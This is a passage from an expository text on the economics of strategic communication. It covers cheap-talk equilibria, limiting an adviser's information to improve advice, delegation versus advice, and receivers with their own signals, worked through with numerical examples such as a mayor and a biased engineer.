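- buy only in the states where all three players want to
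- refuse only in the states where all three players want to

He can reach the same outcomes without a mediator. But a filter is still useful when the two senders disagree. Suppose a mayor is deciding whether to build a bridge and has two advisers, a councillor from each side of the river. Three states are equally likely, and building gives the following payoffs.

| State | East councillor | West councillor | Mayor |
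|---|---|---|---|
| Best site favours the east | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Best site favours the west | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| No sound site | 1 | 1 | −5 |

If the councillors know the state, the mayor and the two councillors never all agree on whether to build. Either councillor alone would recommend building in one good state and in the bad one, which would give the mayor an average of (1 − 5)/2 = −2 across those two states. The mayor therefore builds nothing and gets 0. If the councillors learn only whether there is a sound site, the mayor gets 2/3 on average. When there is a sound site, each councillor expects to gain 0.5 from the bridge, so both recommend it. When there isn't, both would still like the bridge, but neither can get it built alone.

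Arieli and colleagues find the receiver's best filter for two senders by treating the possible equilibria separately. Those in which he follows one sender reduce to the one-sender problem. For the equilibrium in which he buys only when both senders say "buy", let a and b be the two senders' gains from a sale. The filter must maximise the sum of p·r·x while keeping the sums of p·a·x and p·b·x both at least 0. The printed version omits p, which makes no difference only if all states are equally likely. Each sender has one condition instead of two, because a sender who sees "refuse" can't cause a sale by lying. With k states, this gives a linear program with k unknowns and 2k + 2 constraints. The resulting filter can still fail if the receiver would rather buy on seeing "refuse", which is easy to check afterwards. The case in which he refuses only when both say "refuse" works the same way.

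With three or more fully informed senders, the receiver needs no filter. He asks all of them for the state, believes the majority and takes his best action. If the others tell the truth, one liar can't change the majority, so no sender gains by lying. The receiver then gets the most he could get in every state.

This fails if the senders can lie jointly. If three dealers all profit from good fakes, two of them can form a majority by agreeing to call a fake an original. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Resilient Information Aggregation*, worked out the limits of majority rule when a mediator collects the senders' reports and recommends one of two actions. If every group that might lie jointly contains fewer than half of the senders, any outcome at least as good for the receiver as acting on the prior is possible in equilibrium, whatever the senders want. If larger groups can collude,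 the possible outcomes also depend on the senders' payoffs. Such groups are a realistic worry online, where one person can post under several names. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of senders, but the paper reduces all their constraints to m² inequalities for m states, so the receiver's best outcome can still be computed quickly.

A filter can also protect against joint lying. If three dealers have the payoffs of the original art example and know only whether the piece is an original, each would lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so they have nothing to gain by lying, even together.

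### More than two actions

With more actions, even games without a filter can be very hard to solve. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, proved that finding the fully informed sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is also NP-hard to find an equilibrium that gives the sender a payoff within 1/113,792 of the best. A similar result holds for the sum of the players' payoffs. It is NP-hard even to decide whether any equilibrium is better for the receiver than babbling.

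The proof turns a logic puzzle into a cheap-talk game. The puzzle is to assign "true" or "false" to each variable in a list without breaking any of a set of rules, each involving three variables. In the game, the sender's messages group states together, and she earns most when her groups correspond to an assignment that covers as many variables as possible without breaking a rule. Finding her best equilibrium therefore solves the puzzle.

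Persuasion, by contrast, can be solved as a linear program for any number of actions. Babichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to two features of cheap talk. In each state the sender may use only messages that are best for her in that state, and she can deviate only to messages that she sometimes uses, since the receiver has no settled interpretation of any others. Linear programming can handle either feature alone but not both. The cheap talk problem is easy if the number of states is fixed or if there are only two actions. With two actions, we need only check whether the receiver would follow the sender, which takes time proportional to the number of states.

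These results do not show that the best *filter* is hard to find. A filter can even make a game simpler, as in Babichenko and colleagues' example with two equally likely states and four actions. The sender's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| 1 | 3, −5 | −2, −2 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |

A fully informed sender gets at most 1/2. To get it, she must randomise between two messages in each state. The receiver must respond to one message by tossing a coin between actions 1 and 2, and to the other by tossing a coin between actions 3 and 4. Suppose instead that she sees only a signal that is right three times in four. If it points to state 0 and she reports it, action 2 is among his best responses, and it gives her an expected payoff of ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1. If she lied, he would take action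 3 and she would get −1. The same holds for state 1 with the actions reversed, so she tells the truth and gets 1, which is also her persuasion payoff. The receiver gets 1 in both cases.

Arieli and colleagues leave open whether a fast method exists for finding the best filter with three or more actions. We could assume with two actions that the receiver never tosses a coin, but with three he sometimes must. Lyu and Suen (2022) found this in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, which solves the sender's problem for two states and any finite number of actions. The sender's incentives then depend on the receiver's probabilities multiplied by the filter's, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Ichihashi's result for the receiver also fails with three actions. But if there are only two states and the sender can commit, limiting her information never helps the receiver, however many actions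 he has.

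## Advice on a scale: why a sender who knows less can tell more

Many decisions are about how much to do rather than whether to do it. Suppose a mayor can spend anything from nothing to one million pounds on repairing a road. The right amount depends on the damage, which only the town engineer has inspected. Whatever she finds, she wants to spend a little more than he would. A receiver with only two actions can do no better than follow the sender's advice or ignore it, but the mayor, choosing on a scale, can also use the engineer's advice as a rough guide. Her advice is sometimes more useful to him if her inspection was less precise.

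### Why exact figures are not credible

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of advice on a scale. In its most common version, the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Here the state is the amount, in millions, that the mayor would spend if he had seen the damage himself. If he spends a when the state is x, he loses (a − x)² and the engineer loses (a − x − b)². The bias b is the extra amount she always wants him to spend.

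With squared losses, the mayor's best action is the posterior mean, the average value of the state given what he has learned. If he learns nothing, he spends 0.5, and his expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

The receiver can't simply believe exact figures. If he did, an engineer who found a state of 0.4 would report 0.4 plus her bias b and get exactly what she wanted. If he subtracted b from every figure, she would add 2b instead. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium avoids this escalation because the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which one contains the state.

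Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the engineer's bias. An engineer who finds the state exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between reporting the lower one and the upper one. If she strictly preferred one report, an engineer who found the state just inside the other interval would prefer it too, and would misreport. The mayor responds to each report with the midpoint of the reported interval. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one has length M, his two possible actions are L/2 below the border and M/2 above it, so the point halfway between them is (M − L)/4 above the border. The engineer's ideal action is b above the border, and she is indifferent only if it is at that halfway point. So (M − L)/4 = b, which gives M = L + 4b.

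This limits how many intervals fit on the scale. If the shortest has length L, N intervals have a total length of NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if b is less than 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, and four below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

With a bias of 0.05, for example, the engineer can use up to three intervals, with lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Low figures are more precise than high ones because the mayor knows the engineer doesn't want to understate the damage.

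The mayor's loss follows from the lengths. Within an interval of length L his expected squared error is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval adds L³/12 to his loss. Summing over N intervals gives the formula in Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*:

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what he would lose if the N intervals were equally long, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. Suppose the bias is 0.02, which allows up to five intervals. The loss is 0.0833 with one interval, 0.0212 with two, 0.0103 with three, 0.0072 with four and 0.0065 with five. Adding an interval always lowers the loss, as long as the bias allows it.

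### Which equilibrium to expect

If there is an equilibrium with five intervals, there is also one with four, and one in which the engineer babbles. The usual reason to expect the equilibrium with the most intervals is that both players prefer it. On average, the mayor's action is right for him and b less than the engineer wants, so her expected loss is his plus b². Having more intervals lowers his expected loss, and therefore lowers hers by the same amount. Crawford and Sobel proved a more general version without assuming a uniform state or squared losses.

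However, the players agree only before the sender learns the state. Suppose the bias is 0.126, which allows two intervals, from 0 to 0.248 and from 0.248 to 1. The mayor spends 0.124 if the engineer reports the first interval and 0.624 if she reports the second. If she finds that the state is 0.2, she wants him to spend 0.326. She would then prefer babbling, because he would spend 0.5, which is closer to 0.326 than 0.124 is.

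Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gave two further reasons to doubt the usual argument. First, the argument assumes that players will cooperate in choosing an equilibrium, although the game doesn't otherwise assume cooperation. Second, in some games with costly signals, standard tests of what players could reasonably believe rule out the equilibrium that everyone prefers.

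In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) proposed a different test, No Incentive to Separate. An equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state would not want to prove that she was in it, if she could. With a bias of 0.126, an engineer who finds no damage wants the mayor to spend 0.126. If she could prove there was no damage, he would spend nothing, which is 0.126 from her ideal. Under babbling he spends 0.5, which is 0.374 from her ideal, so she would rather prove it, and babbling fails. With two intervals he spends 0.124, almost exactly what she wants, so that equilibrium passes. In the uniform model only the finest equilibrium passes, except that two pass when the bias is exactly at a threshold.

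Kartik's model gives a reason to ask what a sender would do with proof, even in a game where nobody can prove anything. Suppose the engineer must also file a written estimate, and falsifying it takes a little effort, which increases with the distance from the truth. When this effort is small enough, she files the highest possible estimate whatever the state, and conveys information only through what she says informally. If she unexpectedly filed a low estimate, the mayor would conclude, under Kartik's assumption about beliefs, that the state was the lowest one. An engineer in the lowest state can therefore reveal it, and an equilibrium survives only if she doesn't want to. In the uniform model, only the finest equilibrium survives, however little effort lying takes.

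Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reached a single informative equilibrium in another way. They assumed that higher states never lead to lower messages and that higher messages never lead to lower actions. If players then repeatedly discard dominated strategies, only one equilibrium remains under a standard condition on payoffs. Players who keep adjusting to each other's last strategy also reach this equilibrium.

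These arguments are reasons to expect informative talk, but each adds something to the game, such as a small penalty for lying or an agreed order of messages. Babbling is still an equilibrium of the original game.

### An engineer who knows less

Now suppose the engineer sees only a signal about the state. Apart from a constant she can't influence, her expected loss from an action depends on the signal only through her posterior mean. If that mean is m, she wants the action m + b.

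If the sender truthfully reports her posterior mean m, the mayor chooses m, which is b below her ideal. If she instead claims the next higher mean she might have had, m′, the mayor chooses m′, which misses her ideal by |m′ − m − b|. When m′ is less than 2b above m, this miss is smaller than b, so she gains by lying. When m′ is at least 2b above m, it overshoots her ideal by b or more, and she does no better than with the truth. Claiming a lower mean is always worse for her. She is therefore willing to report truthfully exactly when her possible posterior means are at least 2b apart.

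The simplest such filter divides the scale into equal cells and shows the engineer only which cell contains the state. The means of neighboring cells are one cell-width apart, so she reports honestly if the cells are at least 2b wide. With a bias of 0.126, the cells must be at least 0.252 wide, so the scale can hold three. The mayor's loss is then 1/108, or about 0.0093. With a fully informed engineer, the loss is 0.0367, and even the best mediator could reduce it by only about 0.000001.

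A fully informed engineer must use unequal intervals, while a less informed one can use equal cells. An engineer who sees the state exactly knows when it is near the top of an interval. The mayor's response is then well below the state and even further below what the engineer wants, so she is tempted to report the next interval. To deter her, the next interval must be long enough that its midpoint is too high even for her. An engineer who sees only which cell the state is in can't tell whether it is near the top or the bottom. She has to choose one report for the whole cell, and the mayor's response to a report of the next cell would, on average, be too high for her.

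The filter helps the engineer as much as it helps the mayor. Her loss is still his plus b², so three cells reduce it from 0.0526 to 0.0251. At least until the state is known, the two must therefore agree on which filter is best, whereas the dealer and the collector could disagree.

Three equal cells also allow equilibria in which the engineer says less than she knows. In one, she says only whether the state is in the lowest third, and the mayor's loss is 0.0278, still below the 0.0367 he gets from the best equilibrium with a fully informed engineer. This equilibrium passes the No Incentive to Separate test if we apply it to an engineer with the lowest signal, because the mayor already treats her as he would if she could prove what she saw. Babbling fails the same test. So the filter helps even if the players don't find their best equilibrium, as long as they don't babble.

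Finer cells don't always help. Suppose, with the same bias, that the engineer at first learns only which half of the scale contains the state. She reports it honestly, because the means of the two halves, 0.25 and 0.75, are far enough apart, and the mayor's loss is 0.0208. Then she buys a better instrument that shows her which quarter the state is in. She still knows which half it is in, so her new information is better in Blackwell's sense. But when the state is in the second quarter, her posterior mean is now 0.375 and she wants to spend 0.501. That is slightly closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so she would claim the state was in the upper half. In the best remaining equilibrium, she says only whether the state is in the lowest quarter, and the mayor's loss rises to 0.0365, barely less than if she knew the state exactly.

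| What the engineer can see | What she reports | Mayor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.0833 |
| Which half | Which half | 0.0208 |
| Which third | Which third | 0.0093 |
| Which quarter | Lowest quarter or not | 0.0365 |
| The exact state | One of two intervals | 0.0367 |

Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, showed that the quality of what a sender communicates is highest when her own information is imperfect. They suggested applying this result to a stock analyst who advises investors about a firm's value. An analyst with better research may therefore publish less useful advice.

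### Fitting in a fourth signal

The engineer can't report quarters honestly because their means are 0.25 apart and she needs them to be at least 0.252 apart. Making the four cells unequal doesn't help. The means of two neighbouring cells are always half their combined width apart, so every pair of neighbours must have a combined width of at least 4b, where b is her bias. Four cells contain two separate pairs, which need a total width of at least 8b. With a bias of 0.126, that is 1.008, slightly more than the scale's length of 1.

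Attila Ambrus and Luke Zhao found that a fourth signal does fit if the filter garbles the middle two. Their working paper is *Optimal Information Structures for Strategic Communication* (2026); an earlier version had a different title. At a bias of 0.126, the construction works as follows.

1. Start with four equal cells. Their means are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so each gap between neighbours is 0.25, which is 0.002 too small.
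2. Make the outer cells narrower by moving their inner borders from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.244 and 0.756. The means of the lower two cells both fall by 0.003, to 0.122 and 0.372. The means of the upper two both rise by 0.003, to 0.628 and 0.878. The outer gaps are still 0.25, but the middle gap has grown to 0.256, which is 0.004 more than it needs to be.
3. Swap the middle two signals at random one time in 128. Some fairly high states now produce the second signal, so its mean rises by 0.002 to 0.374. Some fairly low states produce the third, so its mean falls by 0.002 to 0.626.

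The means are now 0.122, 0.374, 0.626 and 0.878, and every gap is exactly 0.252. The swaps narrow the middle gap, which was wider than it needed to be, and widen the outer gaps, which were too narrow. An engineer with the lowest signal can still claim to have seen the second, but the second now indicates slightly more damage, so the mayor would overspend by exactly enough to cancel the engineer's gain.

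Each swap makes the signals less accurate, so the filter should use as few as possible. With one swap in 128, the mayor's loss is 0.0055, compared with 0.0093 for three equal cells. Four equal cells would give 0.0052 if the engineer reported them honestly, so the swaps reduce accuracy very little. A similar design, with narrower outer cells and more frequent swaps, beats three equal cells until the bias reaches about 0.134.

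The construction also shows when garbling can be worthwhile. If a filter mixes two neighbouring signals, mixing them less moves their means apart and makes the signals more accurate. The only possible drawback is that each mean also moves closer to its neighbour on the other side. If both these outer gaps were more than 2b, the filter could mix a little less and the mayor would be better off, so in the best filter at least one outer gap must be exactly 2b.

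Ambrus and Zhao prove more generally that the best filter divides the scale into consecutive regions. Some regions are ordinary cells that each produce one signal, and in the others the filter partly mixes neighbouring signals. In *Essays on Theories of Information Economics and Industrial Organization*, Zhao (2026) calls this result a partial characterization. The theorem rules out filters that mix up states from distant parts of the scale, but it doesn't fully specify where each region begins and ends.

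The proof uses a graph that Gentzkow and Kamenica devised in 2016. For any filter, we plot the probability that the posterior mean is below each point on the scale. The area under this plot up to a point x gives a second curve, which can never rise above the corresponding curve for a fully informed sender. For a uniform state, that upper limit is x²/2. With a finite number of signals, the second curve consists of straight pieces that bend at the posterior means. A piece touches x²/2 where the filter makes a clean cut between two neighbouring signals and stays below it where the filter mixes them. In the four-signal filter, the pieces for the outer borders touch the limit at 0.244 and 0.756. The middle piece passes just below it, at a height of 0.1245 rather than 0.125 at the centre of the scale. Choosing a filter then means drawing a curve whose bends are at least 2b apart, which is much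 easier than describing every possible random signal.

### Advice or authority

The mayor could let the engineer set the budget instead of listening to her advice. A fully informed engineer would then spend b more than he wants in every state, and his loss would be b². With a bias of b = 0.126, that loss is 0.0159, less than half of what he loses by taking her advice.

Handing the decision to a fully informed engineer beats taking her advice whenever she can say anything useful. With two or more intervals, the second term of the loss formula is at least b², which is the loss from delegating, and the first term adds to it. Delegating also beats having no advice as long as b² is below 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.289. Wouter Dessein argued in 2002 that a principal should let a perfectly informed expert decide if their preferences are not too far apart. The principal has to accept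 the expert's bias but gets the full benefit of her knowledge.

Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, showed that the result is reversed if the principal can restrict the precision of the expert's information, even without seeing that information himself. In the uniform model, equal cells are enough to show why. Let N be the largest number of equal cells that are each at least 2b wide. With N + 1 cells, each would be narrower than 2b, so b is greater than 1/(2(N + 1)), and the loss from delegation, b², is greater than 1/(4(N + 1)²). The loss from advice based on N cells is only 1/(12N²), which is smaller whenever N is at least 2, meaning b is at most 1/4. A mayor who can limit what the engineer learns should therefore keep the decision for himself at any such bias.

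He might try to improve on full delegation by capping what she may spend. Jain and Roy show that if she is fully informed and the bias b is at most 1/2, the best rule he could commit to lets her choose any amount up to 1 − b. His loss is then b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0132 in the example. Three equal cells still give him a smaller loss, and equal cells do better than the cap at every bias up to 1/4.

The engineer's own ranking is different, as this comparison at a bias of 0.126 shows.

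| Arrangement | Mayor's loss | Engineer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0992 |
| Advice from a fully informed engineer | 0.0367 | 0.0526 |
| Fully informed engineer decides | 0.0159 | 0 |
| Fully informed engineer decides, up to 0.874 | 0.0132 | 0.0053 |
| Advice based on three equal cells | 0.0093 | 0.0251 |
| Advice based on four signals, middle two garbled | 0.0055 | 0.0214 |

She would most like to know everything and make the decision herself. But if she is only advising the mayor, she would rather know less, as long as the mayor is aware that she knows less.

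Ivanov also found that limiting the expert's information and delegating the decision can be substitutes or complements, depending on how much the principal can influence which policies the expert may choose. The uniform model has examples of both. If the mayor lets the engineer spend any amount, he loses b² plus any loss caused by her ignorance, so he should limit her knowledge or hand over the decision, but not both.

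Giving the adviser less information can help the mayor if he lets her choose the spending but restricts her to a short menu. Suppose the bias is 0.3. If she knows the state exactly, she can't give him useful advice, and letting her choose under the best cap leaves him with a loss of 0.054. Now suppose she learns only which half of the scale contains the state and must choose between spending 0.3 and 0.8. In the lower half she wants 0.55, which is equally far from both, so she is willing to choose 0.3. In the upper half she wants 1.05 and chooses 0.8. The mayor overspends by 0.05 on average, but his loss falls to 0.0233. He has to commit to the menu, because once he knew that the state was in the lower half, he would rather spend 0.25.

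### Small and large biases

The relative advantage of a filter grows as the players' interests get closer. When the bias is small, a fully informed engineer can use at most about 1/√(2b) intervals. Each of the two terms in the loss formula is then about b/6, so the mayor loses about b/3. With a filter, the cells can be equal and as narrow as 2b, which reduces his loss to (2b)²/12, or b²/3. If he delegates, he loses b².

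At a bias of 0.01, a fully informed engineer can use only seven intervals. The shortest is 0.023 long and the longest is 0.263, so when the damage is severe, the mayor learns little more than that it is in roughly the top quarter of the scale. His loss is 0.0033, which delegation reduces to 0.0001. If the engineer sees only which of 50 equal cells contains the state, his loss falls to 0.000033, about a hundredth of his loss when she is fully informed. Halving a small bias roughly halves the loss from fully informed advice but divides the other two losses by four.

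No other filter does noticeably better than equal cells when the bias is small. In any equilibrium under any filter, we can merge all the signals on which the engineer sends the same message. As with two actions, she is still willing to send that message after the merge, and the mayor's action is the posterior mean of the merged signal. His possible actions must therefore be at least 2b apart. Even if he could always pick the one nearest to the true state, his average squared error between two neighbouring actions would be at least (2b)²/12. A filter can do better than this only at the two ends of the scale, which matter less as the bias shrinks.

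The same reasoning shows that a filter can't restore communication when the bias is above 1/4. Suppose the mayor took two or more different actions under some filter, and consider the lowest, which he takes with probability p. The mean state in those cases is at least p/2, because the lowest states with total probability p run from 0 to p. By the same argument from the top of the scale, the mean state in all other cases is at most (1 + p)/2. The two means therefore differ by at most 1/2. But every other action has to be at least 2b above the lowest one, and with a bias above 1/4 that is more than 1/2. So the mayor must take the same action every time, whatever the filter. Limiting the engineer's knowledge improves her advice, but the only new bias at which it lets her give any is exactly 1/4, where she can honestly report which half of the scale the state is in, while a fully informed engineer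 can only babble.

This limit applies because the engineer knows which filter she faces. In *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, Ivanov and Sam let the receiver choose the filter in secret. They show that he can get perfect information from her, however large her bias, by picking at random between two filters. Either filter would reveal the state perfectly to anyone who knew which one was in use.

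In the uniform model, the mayor could give the engineer a gauge that shows either the state or 1 minus the state, each with probability 1/2, and not tell her which. If it reads 0.3, she can't tell whether the state is 0.3 or 0.7. If she adds 0.1 to the reading, she raises spending by 0.1 in one case and lowers it by 0.1 in the other. Her expected loss rises from b² to b² + 0.01, because the loss from lowering spending outweighs the gain from raising it. Any other false report also increases her expected loss. She therefore reports what she sees, and the mayor, who knows how he set the gauge, learns the exact state.

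## When the receiver learns more

So far the receiver has known only the prior and what the sender tells him. Most people who ask for advice know a little more than that, or could learn more. Extra information never harms a lone decision maker, but it can harm a receiver, because the sender may reveal less to someone who has information of his own.

### A survey that silences the engineer

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives a small example that fits the mayor and the engineer. Repairing the road costs 0, 1/2 or 1 million, each with probability 1/3. The engineer knows the cost and always wants the mayor to spend 1/3 million more than that.

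If the mayor has no information of his own, the engineer can credibly tell him whether there is damage, but not how much. When she reports damage, he spends 3/4, halfway between the two possible amounts. If she finds no damage, she wants him to spend 1/3. Spending nothing misses this by 1/3 and spending 3/4 misses it by 5/12, so she tells him the road is fine. She couldn't honestly report all three amounts, because when there is no damage she would rather have him spend 1/2, which misses her ideal by only 1/6. The mayor is off by 1/4 whenever there is damage, so his expected loss is ⅔ × 1/16 = 1/24, or about 0.0417.

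Now suppose he also has a drone survey that only he can see. Both players know how accurate it is.

| Survey shows | If the true cost is 0 | If it is 1/2 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

The survey would reduce the mayor's loss to 0.0278 if the engineer kept reporting as before, but it gives her a reason to report damage when she finds none. In that case, the survey shows 0 seven times in ten and 1/2 otherwise. If it shows 0, the mayor, believing her report, concludes that the cost is 1/2 and spends that amount, since the survey never shows 0 when the cost is 1. If it shows 1/2, he spends 0.65. Both amounts are fairly close to the 1/3 she wants. Her expected loss is 0.0495 if she lies and 0.1111 if she tells the truth, so she reports damage whatever she finds.

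No other informative equilibrium replaces the one that broke down, so the mayor has to rely on the survey alone. His expected loss rises to 6/85, or 0.0706, and the engineer's rises by the same amount.

The mayor can't fix this by promising to ignore the survey. Once she has reported damage, the survey helps him judge whether the cost is 1/2 or 1, so she knows he would look at it. A second adviser would be easier to ignore, because there is always an equilibrium in which that adviser babbles and the mayor loses nothing by not listening. But the survey is informative whatever he expects of it, so he doesn't ignore it in any equilibrium.

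### Why exaggeration becomes cheaper

With squared losses, the engineer's expected loss from a message is the squared distance between her ideal and the mayor's average response, plus the variance of his response. Without the survey, a false report of damage made him spend 0.75, and her loss was 0.1736. With the survey he spends 0.545 on average, which reduces the squared distance to 0.0448. Moreno de Barreda calls this the information effect. The survey moves his spending towards the truth, so exaggerating is less likely to make him overshoot what she wants.

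The second part rises from 0 to 0.0047 because she can't predict what the survey will show. This is the risk effect. It makes lying less attractive, but in the example it is much too small to matter.

The same two effects appear when the state can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the mayor observes it with symmetric noise. Moreno de Barreda studies equilibria in which the engineer reports an interval, as in the standard model. Higher intervals are wider and so less precise, which makes the mayor rely more on his own signal. Both effects are therefore stronger for the higher of two neighbouring reports. When the state is on the border between the two intervals, the information effect makes the higher report more attractive to the engineer and the risk effect makes it less attractive.

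Any signal of this kind, however noisy, prevents some engineers with a bias below 1/4 from telling the mayor anything, even though they could have told him something if he had no signal. And no matter how small the bias is, a precise enough signal ends communication altogether.

The first result is easiest to see at a bias of 1/4. An engineer who finds no damage wants the mayor to spend 0.25. If the mayor has no signal of his own, she is equally happy for him to learn the truth and spend nothing or to learn nothing and spend 0.5. If he has a signal, his spending after an uninformative message moves towards the truth, so she strictly prefers to tell him nothing useful. Since this preference is strict, it also holds at biases slightly below 1/4.

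Whether the mayor loses overall depends on how good his signal is. He is slightly worse off with it when the bias is 0.05 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without the signal, the engineer's three intervals meet at 0.133 and 0.467, and the mayor's loss is 0.0159. With it, they meet at 0.086 and 0.390, so the top interval, already the least informative, is wider. Her reports alone would now leave him with a loss of 0.0213, and his signal reduces this only to 0.0162.

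As the noise shrinks, she says less. She uses two intervals once the standard deviation is below about 0.193, and says nothing once it is below about 0.09. The mayor's loss is greatest at 0.193, where the third interval disappears. He does better than an oblivious mayor only when the standard deviation is below about 0.17, so a good survey is worth having and a mediocre one isn't. (If the bias is 1/4 or more, he has no advice to lose, and any survey helps.)

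Charging the mayor for the survey can make the engineer's reports even less informative. When her bias is between 1/12 and 1/4, she has two possible reports, and over a range of prices he buys the survey only after the higher one. An engineer on the border between the two reports prefers that the mayor have the survey, so she has an extra reason to choose the higher one.

### Knowing as much as the adviser

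Lai (2014), in *Expert advice for amateurs*, considers a receiver who knows only whether the state is above or below a threshold that he alone knows. He too gets worse advice than a receiver without this information. With some thresholds he is worse off overall, for instance when the threshold is so close to one end of the scale that he learns almost nothing from it. But in Lai's examples, a receiver who doesn't yet know his threshold always expects to gain from having this information when the bias is moderate.

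*Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) uses a simplified version in which the threshold is at the middle of the scale and both players know this. With a bias of 0.126, a fully informed engineer could tell an oblivious mayor whether the damage was above or below 0.248. Suppose the damage is just below 0.248, and she says it is above. An oblivious mayor would spend 0.624. A mayor who knows that the damage is in the lower half would conclude that it was between 0.248 and 0.5 and spend 0.374, which is exactly what the engineer wants.

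In this case she can't tell him anything. The lower half has length 1/2, so a bias of 0.126 there matters as much as a bias of 0.252 on the full scale, which is above the limit of 1/4. But his loss still falls from 0.0367 to 0.0208, because knowing which half the state is in is worth more to him than her advice was.

When the receiver has only two actions, even a tiny bias can end communication. Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, analyse a game that can be illustrated with a film. A producer must choose between a happy and a sad ending, and each is equally likely to be the one audiences will prefer. He and the director each get 1 if he picks that one. He gets an extra 0.1 if the ending is happy, and she gets an extra 0.1 if it is sad. He therefore wants the happy ending if the chance that audiences will prefer it is at least 45%, while she wants it only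 if that chance is at least 55%.

The director has held a test screening, which points to the better ending 80% of the time. If the producer knows nothing, the director reports the result honestly and he follows her advice. His expected payoff is 0.8 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.85.

Suppose he then holds his own screening, which is right 77% of the time, and she still reports honestly. When their results conflict, the happy ending has a 54% chance of being better if her result favoured it and a 46% chance if his did. He chooses the happy ending in both cases, so her report changes his decision only when his own screening favours the sad ending.

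If her screening favours the happy ending, her recommendation matters only if his result favours the sad one. In that case, the happy ending has a 54% chance of being better, slightly less than she requires. So she recommends the sad ending whatever her screening showed, and he learns nothing from her. Relying on his own result gives him 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.82.

His screening does this damage if it is right between about 76.6% and 80% of the time. If it is less accurate, she stays honest and he follows her whatever his own result is, so he gains nothing from screening. If it is more accurate than hers, he does better without her.

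The harm doesn't require a bonus as large as 0.1. If the two screenings are equally accurate, conflicting results cancel out, and both endings are equally likely to be better. Even a tiny bonus then determines which ending she prefers, and she can tell him nothing. This result requires the producer to choose between separate actions. If he could choose any mixture on a scale and the screenings still had only a few possible results, she would report honestly whenever her bias was small enough.

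### When an informed receiver hears more

The mayor's drone survey did harm because its mistakes were usually small, so it corrected the engineer's exaggerations. Ishida and Shimizu (2012) study a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and the receiver doesn't know which. If the survey in the three-state example is exact 55% of the time and otherwise shows one of the three costs at random, it is still right 70% of the time in every state.

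Suppose the engineer finds no damage but reports some. If the survey shows 0, the mayor believes her and dismisses the reading as noise, because a survey that worked would have shown damage. He spends 3/4, as he would without a survey. If the survey shows 1/2, he spends 0.588, and if it shows 1, he spends 0.912. Her expected loss from lying is now 0.181, slightly more than when he was oblivious, so she tells the truth. His loss falls from 0.0417 to 0.0268.

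On the continuous scale, Ishida and Shimizu prove that a signal of this kind keeps every interval equilibrium of the standard model and adds better ones, whose intervals are more equal in length. With such a signal, the mayor can learn something from the engineer even at a bias of 1/4, where he could otherwise learn nothing.

Moreno de Barreda gives another exception, for senders who strongly dislike risk. Suppose the engineer's loss grows with the sixth power of the error instead of the square. If the receiver has a noisy signal, she can then communicate at a bias of 1/4, but she can report only whether the damage is below 0.012.

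Earlier papers found other ways for the receiver's knowledge to help. Daniel Seidmann showed in 1990 that it can separate senders who rank the receiver's actions in the same order but feel differently about gambles. For example, suppose a large grant, a small grant and no grant are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a theatre director if she is planning a classic season, and 3, 1 and 0 if she is planning an experimental one. The council wants to give a classic season a small grant. It wants to give an experimental season a large grant if it liked the last one and nothing if it didn't. Only the council knows whether it liked the last one.

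If the director thinks both are equally likely, saying "experimental" is a gamble worth 1.5 to her. She prefers the small grant if her season is classic and the gamble if it is experimental, so she tells the truth. If she knew what the council thought of the last season, she would always choose the message that brought the larger grant, and the council would learn nothing from it.

In a 1996 model by Joel Watson, the sender and receiver hold complementary pieces of information. The sender can't tell which action would be best for her, so she does best to report honestly. In a model by Wojciech Olszewski, the sender wants to appear honest, and the receiver can use his own information to check what she says.

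The receiver's information can also benefit a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) gives an example with two equally likely states, in which a minister can adopt policy 0, adopt policy 1 or do nothing. He adopts a policy only if he is at least 60% sure that it matches the state. A lobbyist who knows the state gets 3 from policy 0, 4 from policy 1 and 1 if the minister does nothing.

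If the receiver has no information of his own, the sender's best equilibrium gives her a payoff of 3. In state 1 she always says "1". In state 0 she says "1" two thirds of the time and "0" otherwise. When he hears "1", he is therefore exactly 60% sure that the state is 1 and is willing to randomise. He then adopts policy 1 with probability 2/3, which makes both messages worth 3 to her.

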